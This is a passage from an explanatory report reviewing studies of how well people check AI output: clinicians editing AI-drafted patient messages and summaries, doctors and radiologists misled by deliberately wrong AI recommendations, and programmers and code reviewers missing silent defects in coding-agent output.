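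Researchers nevertheless often rely on such counts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025 and found that they commonly measured message length and edit distance (how far the final text differs from the draft). To measure checking, someone has to find the errors in the draft and see which remain in the version that was sent. Hospitals may already have the necessary records. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used 146,681 sets of messages from about three months at Stanford Health Care, each containing a patient's message, the AI's draft and the clinician's final reply. A hospital could have doctors review a few hundred such sets without planting any errors.

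### Whether editing a draft saves time

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Soumik Mandal and colleagues at New York University used computer logs to follow 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff who started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for those who wrote from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But staff chose which drafts to use, and they may have picked the ones for simple messages, which would have been quick to answer anyway.

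Staff used only 19.4% of the drafts they saw. If the medians are treated as averages, using 19 of every 100 drafts would save about 19 × 24 = 456 seconds. That saving would disappear if staff spent more than about six seconds looking at each of the other 81. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time spent reading the patient's message. For a ten-second message, that would be more than thirteen extra seconds. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

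An earlier study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, looked at everyone who had access to drafts, so it included the time spent on drafts that physicians did not use. Access was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. This is compatible with the New York result, since drafts can save time on the replies that use them without shortening the working day.

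Researchers at Dartmouth estimated how much editing drafts would need instead of timing anyone. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected 146,000 patient messages and the replies that clinicians had written to them. They used most of these exchanges to train models and set aside about 2,000 for building tests. In the tests, software compared each AI draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply written by a clinician, and calculated two shares:

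Precision (P) = share of the draft that the clinician could keep

Recall (R) = share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers

Edit-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The researchers average the combined score over the messages and interpret the result as the reduction in editing work. On a set of 100 partly synthetic messages, the best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, or about a quarter less editing. One clinician's reply, used as the draft for another clinician, scored only 0.24. Competent clinicians answer the same message in different ways, so a low score doesn't mean that a draft is bad.

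The calculation also assumes that the editor knows what the reply should contain and changes the draft until it matches. Many physicians in Biro's simulation did much less than that. A real doctor may spend far less time editing than the score implies, either because they accept a different but adequate reply or because they miss what is wrong with the draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that editing may take longer than writing, but leaves measuring editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that drafts will help substantially once doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content.

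Hospital summaries are longer than portal messages and draw on many notes, so a draft replaces more writing but leaves more to check. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, AI software wrote daily summaries for 11 hospital physicians. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that they used its text for 57% of 384 discharges. They saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, which was not statistically significant. More than 65% thought they had saved time, and nearly a third estimated that they had saved over 15 minutes per summary.

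The physicians' work exhaustion scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 over the same period. The researchers suggest that the drafts made the work less tiring without making it faster, which could explain why people overestimated the time they saved. But the study included few physicians and compared their scores over time, so other changes on the ward could also have affected them. Three of the ten physicians who answered the survey reported a higher mental load.

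*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital, in which seventeen eye doctors wrote discharge papers for simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing AI drafts. Editing was about a minute faster for summaries, though this difference could be due to chance. It was slower for referral letters.

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Drafts that doctors choose to use save a little time, but the average saving shrinks or disappears when the drafts they read and reject are also counted. Doctors also tend to think they save more time than measurements show.

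Better drafts will reduce rewriting, but someone still has to check even a draft that needs none. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 cancer patients' messages without knowing where the replies came from. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from the health-records company Epic averaged 2.38, while drafts from two newer AI setups averaged about 1.4. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the text in AI-drafted reports but reported no significant time savings. The researchers attribute this to the physicians' responsibility for the whole report, which they had to verify even when it was right. A large time saving may therefore be a warning sign if it comes from physicians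 reading less.

### Finding what a draft leaves out

A doctor can look for false statements by checking each claim in the draft against the patient's record, but to find an omission, as with the alarm missing from the tenant's letter, the doctor has to start from the record and decide which facts matter for this patient. That can take far longer, because a draft might contain ten claims to check, while the record may be hundreds of times longer than the draft.

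Some of what a draft leaves out is not in the patient's record either. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's reply suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The physician knew what else causes nausea in a woman of that age, and might never have thought to ask just from comparing the draft with her message and chart.

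A common weakness of AI drafts is that they leave out questions. Seegmiller and colleagues compared the content of clinicians' replies with that of drafts by three small AI models. The models wrote first without guidance, then with a description of the topics a good reply might cover.

| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | AI without guidance | AI with a list of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% |
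| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% |
| A plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% | 79% |

The clinicians often asked for more information, while the models usually went straight to an assessment and a plan. Such a draft looks more complete than the clinician's reply because it answers the patient instead of asking a question. The list of topics made the models ask more often but did not make them slower to give an assessment.

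Omissions were also the most common fault in the Stanford hospital summaries. Physicians gave feedback on 100 of them and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented details in two. They rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. The researchers say the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but the count includes only omissions that the physicians noticed, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

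*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that 47 of 100 GPT-4 summaries left out relevant information. That model is now old and the rate has probably fallen, so where the errors occurred may be more useful to a checker than how often. Omissions were concentrated in the patient's history and the physical examination findings, while false and invented statements were most common in the plan for what to do next. If a hospital found a similar pattern in its current system, it could tell doctors to start from the original notes when checking the history and examination, and to question each statement in the plan.

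### Links to the record

After its pilot, NYU Langone added a link from every fact in an AI-written summary to the clinical note it came from. These links make false statements faster to check. A doctor who doubts "renal tubular acidosis" can open the note, see the letters RTA next to a description of a car crash, and correct the mistake in seconds. But the doctor must first suspect a mistake, and most of the clinicians in the emergency trial apparently didn't suspect the wrongly expanded abbreviations. Showing the original shorthand beside every expansion might help, because the doctor could see what the model expanded without clicking. NYU Langone planned a randomized trial of its tool to measure the quality of notes and the time doctors spend on them.

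Links don't help doctors catch omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. A side-by-side view of the draft and the source is more promising, since the doctor can start from the source. But the physicians in Biro's study had each patient's message as well as the draft, and most still missed the ketoacidosis. The order of reading may matter more than the layout. A portal could show only the patient's message until the doctor has noted the main concern, then reveal the draft. This would take some of the time that drafting saves, so it makes the most sense for messages that describe new symptoms and the least for requests to move an appointment.

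Seegmiller and colleagues suggest replacing drafted text with a short prompt about a topic to consider, at least where clinicians tend to differ about what to say. For the nauseous patient, a reminder to ask about other causes would have left the physician to choose and write the question, instead of offering a plausible paragraph about diet to approve.

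## Doctors trained in AI literacy and given wrong diagnoses

Hospitals can also train doctors instead of redesigning the drafts. AI-literacy courses teach what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers. The courses are general, so they don't cover the mistakes that a particular hospital's software usually makes. A team at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan has run three randomized trials with doctors who had taken such courses.

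### Three wrong recommendations out of six

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions. For each case, the physicians could consult conventional references and a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and put errors into three of the six for the other. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

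Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). First-choice diagnoses were also less accurate in the group given errors, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

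These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the affected group were correct. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the affected group scored about 28 points lower on the three with errors. The loss was probably larger for physicians who read the errors, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

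Newer models outperform ChatGPT-4o, but that matters less here than in the consultants' experiment, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The trial measured how doctors respond to a wrong recommendation, however rare such recommendations become.

### The missing group of untrained doctors

The trial can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every physician in it had taken the course. The 14-point loss measures only the effect of wrong advice on trained doctors. If untrained doctors had lost 28 points, the training would have halved the damage. It would have made no difference if they had lost 14, and would have made matters worse if they had lost 7, perhaps by encouraging doctors to rely on the model.

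To measure the effect of training, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each with either sound or faulty recommendations. They could then compare the loss caused by faulty recommendations in trained and untrained doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, also concludes that training did not prevent the effect in these doctors but that its own effect remains unknown. The experiment with consultants did include people who used GPT-4 without training, and it found no sign that half an hour of training protected those who received it. The Lahore trial cannot show whether 20 hours would do better.

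Given this result, a hospital cannot treat a certificate in AI literacy as evidence that a doctor will catch the model's errors.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection to the trial. They argued that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the lower scores may not be due to automation bias. A referral letter with the wrong diagnosis might have lowered scores just as much.

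Settling this would take a control group of doctors who receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, attributed to a human colleague. If their performance fell as much as that of the doctors who believed the advice came from ChatGPT, the problem would be how doctors take advice in general. If it fell less, that would point to something specific to machines.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, made nearly this comparison with chest X-rays. They showed eight cases to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants saw it labeled as coming from an AI system and the rest from an experienced radiologist.

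Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in both specialties, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not stop them from following it. About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice, and 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the other physicians, about 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% diagnosed both correctly. Doctors who say they distrust AI may therefore still rely on it.

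This supports the objection but doesn't prove it for the Lahore trial. The advice on the X-rays was brief, whereas a language model writes out a fluent argument, which might persuade doctors differently. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials but only correct advice. It found higher accuracy when the advice was labeled as coming from AI, so the label can affect accuracy in some conditions.

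Whether psychologists call the error automation bias matters more for training than for the patient. If doctors follow any advice that reaches them before they have thought about the case, lessons on the weaknesses of language models leave much of the problem unaddressed. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, while an automated system may present its advice first. They suggest testing whether doctors rely on advice less when they have to ask for it. But the physicians in Lahore could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and its errors still lowered their scores.

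### Trained doctors with and without AI

The Lahore trial also had no group working without AI advice, so its 14-point difference may combine two losses. Doctors given a wrong recommendation missed the help that a correct one would have given, and they may also have been led away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a large benefit from AI in a separate trial by the same team. The 58 physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six cases. Some used only conventional resources, while the others also had an AI model. All had taken a course in using language models, which lasted at least ten hours according to the registration by Akhtar, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*. Physicians with the model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it,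 an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

The gain is about as large as the estimated loss of 28 points on the cases with planted errors. Physicians who received a wrong recommendation may therefore have done about as well as they would have without AI. This comparison is rough because it involves different groups of doctors, who may also have had different cases. A trial comparing sound advice, faulty advice and no advice would test this directly.

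Training may have contributed to the gain, but this trial cannot show that either, because again all the physicians had received it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a similar trial with 50 physicians and GPT-4 that did not test training, and the model hardly helped. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The difference between the two trials could be due to the training, the cases, the way the doctors used the model, or their starting point, since those in Goh's trial had much less to gain.

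In both trials, the model alone did better than the physicians who could consult it. It scored 11.5 points higher in Lahore, and GPT-4 alone reached a median of 92% in Goh's trial. This is the pattern in which a person using a machine does better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. The doctors must have missed some good advice, either by rejecting it or by not reading it. A course that taught them only to be more suspicious could lower their scores. They need to know when to doubt a particular recommendation, and they don't learn that from general training.

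### A traffic light for each recommendation

In its third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the Lahore team tried to supply this information case by case. The team gave 72 physicians trained in AI literacy six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

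*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial's registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes how the signal was meant to work. Three models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each give a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. If the general accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% would average about 82% and turn the light red, even though two of the three are above 85%.

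Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be very small.

The 7.6 points are an average over right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show whether the signal made physicians better at telling the two apart. It may have helped them reject wrong advice without affecting how they treated right advice, or it may have made them more suspicious of all advice, which helps in a test where half the advice is wrong. The table compares the two possibilities using invented figures that fit the result about equally well.

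| Change in score, in points | Signal exposes errors | Signal spreads suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| On wrong advice | +15 | +25 |
| On right advice | 0 | −10 |
| Average when half the advice is wrong | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Average when 5% is wrong | +0.8 | −8.3 |

A hospital whose system is right 95% of the time would gain a little in the first case and lose a lot in the second. The separate effects when advice is right and when it is wrong therefore matter more than the overall score, and researchers should report both.

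The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the colored light together, so either could have produced the gain. The light seems more likely to be the cause, because a general figure resembles the warning that Skitka's students remembered but did not act on.

A hospital could produce the signal for new patients, because the three models need only the case and the recommendation, not the correct answer. The software could rate a case in the time a doctor takes to open it. The hospital would have to make sure that all three models could lawfully process patient records and check the thresholds against its own cases, because accuracy on standard medical tests may differ from accuracy on its patients.

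The lights may be less informative on a ward. In the trial, the researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations, so the models were rating mistakes they might never have made themselves. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 may well repeat it when rating the answer, and the other two models may miss it too. All three would also lack any fact missing from the record, such as the possible pregnancy of the nauseous patient in Dartmouth's example. The light could then be green on a wrong recommendation, and a doctor who had learned to trust it would have less reason to check.

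A hospital could test this cheaply before showing the lights to anyone, by running the three models on past cases with known outcomes and counting how often the light turned red when the system was wrong. If the light proved very reliable, the software could use it to withhold or revise a doubtful recommendation instead of leaving the doctor to challenge it.

### Radiologists and simulated wrong advice

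In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast findings that helps decide what happens next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 suggestions wrong.

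| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of practice. They did best but still got most of these images wrong. There were only five of them, so the exact figure is uncertain. As in the Lahore trial, nobody worked without advice, and 82.3% was their accuracy with a correct suggestion. Their unaided accuracy may have been lower, in which case wrong advice reduced it by less than the drop suggests.

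Knowledge of the subject seems to give some protection against wrong AI advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers looking for weak spots in blood vessels on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, also includes studies in which experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. No study here compared a course in AI with further training in the specialty, but a hospital deciding how to use 20 hours of a doctor's time has some reason to consider the specialty training.

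### Better screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial of breast screening seems to contradict these results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed at screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The researchers' earlier analyses found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

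The counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) are a reason for some caution about the size of the benefit. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI support, 76 more than the 262 found without it. But only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings (82 compared with 93), a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have surfaced later, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths, but it gives no sign that AI support made screening worse overall.

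Dratsch and colleagues compared right advice with wrong advice, while the Swedish researchers compared a screening program that used AI with one that did not. The conditions in the two studies also differed in three ways that could affect how much harm wrong advice did.

| | Dratsch's experiment | Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Researchers made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong | A working system made its own errors |
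| Workflow | One radiologist rated each image with a suggestion | AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two |
| Form of advice | A category for the whole image, with a heatmap | A risk score, with marks on suspicious areas |

The more often an AI is wrong, the more its wrong advice affects the overall result. When 30% of suggestions are wrong, even a modest tendency to follow the wrong ones does considerable harm, whereas a more accurate system can help enough on the other images to outweigh that harm. The Swedish figures combine both effects, so they do not show whether radiologists missed cancers they would have found without AI.

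A small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes suggests that they might have. Ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The additional misses were errors of omission.

A system can have this effect and still improve screening. Suppose the AI marks 85 of 100 cancers, and readers find 74% of those unaided (about 63) and 88% with its help (about 75). At the rates from the eye-tracking study, readers find 11 of the other 15 unaided and 6 with AI. In total, readers find 74 cancers unaided and 81 with AI. Readers with AI therefore find seven more cancers overall, but five fewer of those the AI missed.

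In the Swedish workflow, a second radiologist could also catch a cancer that the first missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that the system scored each examination from 1 to 10, and that two radiologists read those scoring 10. In that study's data, 87% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 on what appears to be the same version of the system, so most women with a detectable cancer would still have had two readers. Sorting the examinations by score may also have weakened the prevalence effect, because cancers are much more common among the high scores. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had neither a second reader nor sorted examinations.

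The form of the advice may matter too. Sánchez argues that a radiologist can check a marked area with little effort by looking at it, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would help explain why wrong diagnoses misled the Lahore physicians so easily. The contrast between the two mammography studies is less clear, because Dratsch's readers also saw a heatmap and the Swedish readers also saw a score. Neither study varied the form of the advice while keeping everything else the same.

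In written work, software could similarly mark the words "very thirsty" in a parent's message about a vomiting child, or the sentence about the carbon monoxide alarm in the tenant's email, and leave the doctor or the repairs officer to decide what it means. They could check each mark in seconds. But in the Swedish design, a radiologist also looked at every image, including those without a mark. If readers looked only at the marked sentences, they would not read anything the software failed to mark.

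## Programmers supervising a coding agent

Programmers can try out an AI's work before anyone depends on it, which a doctor cannot do with a diagnosis or the repairs officer with a letter. They run the code on an example and compare the result with what it should be, but this reveals only the faults that affect the examples they run. The amount of code to check is growing quickly because of coding agents, AI systems that plan a change to a program, edit the files and test the result themselves. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), in June 2026 agents were proposing more than 17 million changes a month on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

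### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks. Most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. In each task, an agent wrote one function, such as a routine that totals a member's charges. Participants could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the code only after it passed automatic checks. The researchers told them these checks covered basic functionality and did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

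Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and had a silent defect that passed the checks in another. In the third, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they began the second round. One silent-defect task had no usable result, which left 71 to analyze.

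### A refund that the code ignored

One task was to write a function that calculates each member's total from a list of charges by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well as cancelled charges. The table shows the effect, using invented amounts.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
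| Approved charge of $50 and cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50 and refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The supplied checks passed because none included a refund that should have changed the total. Testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, wouldn't have exposed the defect either. An approved charge with an equal refund does expose it. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code and checking how it handles refunds.

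Nine of the twelve people who faced this defect fixed it, the best result for any task. Only one of twelve fixed the defect in a task about merging overlapping class times in the same room. The code was supposed to keep a class that ends at 10:00 separate from one that starts at 10:00, but the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the code merged them. Most people know what a refund should do to a bill, but a programmer has to think of testing a class that starts exactly when another ends. Participants were still almost as confident about the class times, with an average rating of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the billing task.

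### Perceived, behavioral and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which participants reported through ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight means finding and fixing the defect.

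Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence across all silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second, even though participants had seen their earlier mistakes between rounds.

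Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. A manager could not use such ratings to compare employees, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

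Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably predict whether someone would catch a defect.

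Programmers who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The Python result matches the studies of radiologists, in which experienced readers resisted wrong AI advice better than beginners did. It therefore matters whether programmers keep improving their programming skills while an AI writes the code.

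### Where the checking broke down

The researchers traced what participants did in each task with a silent defect. The table shows how far participants got in the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect.

| Where checking stopped | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
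| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it successfully | 4 |

In two thirds of these tasks, participants never tested for a specific way the code might fail. General checks included rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. For the repairs officer, a similar check would be rereading the letter to see whether it made sense. One participant, however, noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, ran that test and saw the code fail.

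Participants did better in the second round because they became better at recognizing the defect when their tests revealed it. In the first round, they produced evidence of the defect in 15 tasks and recognized it in 11 of them. In the second, they recognized it in 19 of 20. They did not check more often, since they went beyond the required checks in about 92% of tasks in both rounds.

Participants may have improved because they saw their first results or because they had practice. These effects can't be separated, since every participant saw their results. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Programmers rarely get such feedback at work, because nobody knows which silent defects they missed unless the team planted some.

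Some participants asked the agent to write tests for its own code, but they still had to judge whether those tests were right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) examined this skill in 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true, for instance that the total after a full refund is zero. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

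### The short-lived effect of a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected participants to check more carefully once they had seen the agent fail. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before and after a visible failure. But they fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came in the next task after the failure, compared with 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between.

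The 9% figure comes from only six people, and two more successes would have raised it to 27%. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. In a test that accounted for each person doing several tasks, a difference this large would arise by chance a little under 5% of the time. The researchers call the result suggestive. It fits the 1993 monitoring experiment, in which people kept checking automation whose reliability varied but relaxed when it was constant. If the effect is real, one memorable failure will not keep a reviewer alert for long.

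Catch rates at work could be higher or lower than in this experiment. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two thirds of the tasks, so participants had more reason than usual to be suspicious. If defects are rarer at work, the prevalence effect would lower the catch rate. Participants also worked on short functions, whereas working programmers often have to judge how a change affects a much larger program. But participants had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more if the task had mattered.

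### What happens to review when code gets cheaper

Software teams had a procedure for checking code long before AI. A programmer submits a "pull request", a proposed change to the team's shared code, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the program. AI has made these changes much faster to write, but people still have to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

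| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment, and the records don't show whether those reviewers read the code carefully before approving it.

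AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion, after adjusting for their size and author. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds at their company, so the extra effort may take different forms in different places.

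The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a team undoes a change only after noticing a problem, so these measures would miss a defect like the ignored refund until a member complained about the bill. In *DORA 2025*, a summary of Google's research on software teams, Harvey (2025) reports that AI helps teams complete more work but often reduces stability.

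Reviewers may also relax as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between their earliest and latest reviews, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have become complacent, or learned correctly that the agents' code was usually good. Researchers would need to know how many defects the reviewers missed to tell which explanation is right.

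Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. They asked how often developers reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, compared with the time before AI wrote code. Of those who answered, 47% said this now happened more often and 19% said it happened less often. Subtly incorrect code had become more common according to 40%, and less common according to 26%. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved one problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email, which the team noticed only after accepting the change.

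Reviewers used to be able to judge how closely to read a change by who wrote it. One interviewee said that colleagues who usually wrote working code had needed less scrutiny, but that reviewers now have to read every change as if an intern had written it. Reviewers also said that authors had become less able to explain their own changes, sometimes because they had not read the code themselves.

In the same survey, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their code reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of code, perhaps because the most overloaded reviewers are the most likely to use it. The quality ratings reflect reviewers' own perceptions, and may be as unreliable as the confidence of the participants who missed silent defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues,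 2026) cites evidence that reviewers with AI help find a greater number of minor problems, but not of serious ones.

### Small changes and self-review

Kamalı and colleagues recommend dividing review into stages. AI would gather context, and people would decide at fixed points whether a change may proceed. They have not measured the effect of this approach. The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues had tried simpler practices. When asked for the two most helpful, 27% chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent.

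Only 11% chose blocking changes that are too large, but just 18% had used this rule or seen it used. Among those who had, about six in ten put it in their top two, close to the two thirds for self-review. The low overall ranking therefore reflects how rare the rule is more than how well it works. Newman and colleagues stress that these are opinions and do not show that any of the practices works.

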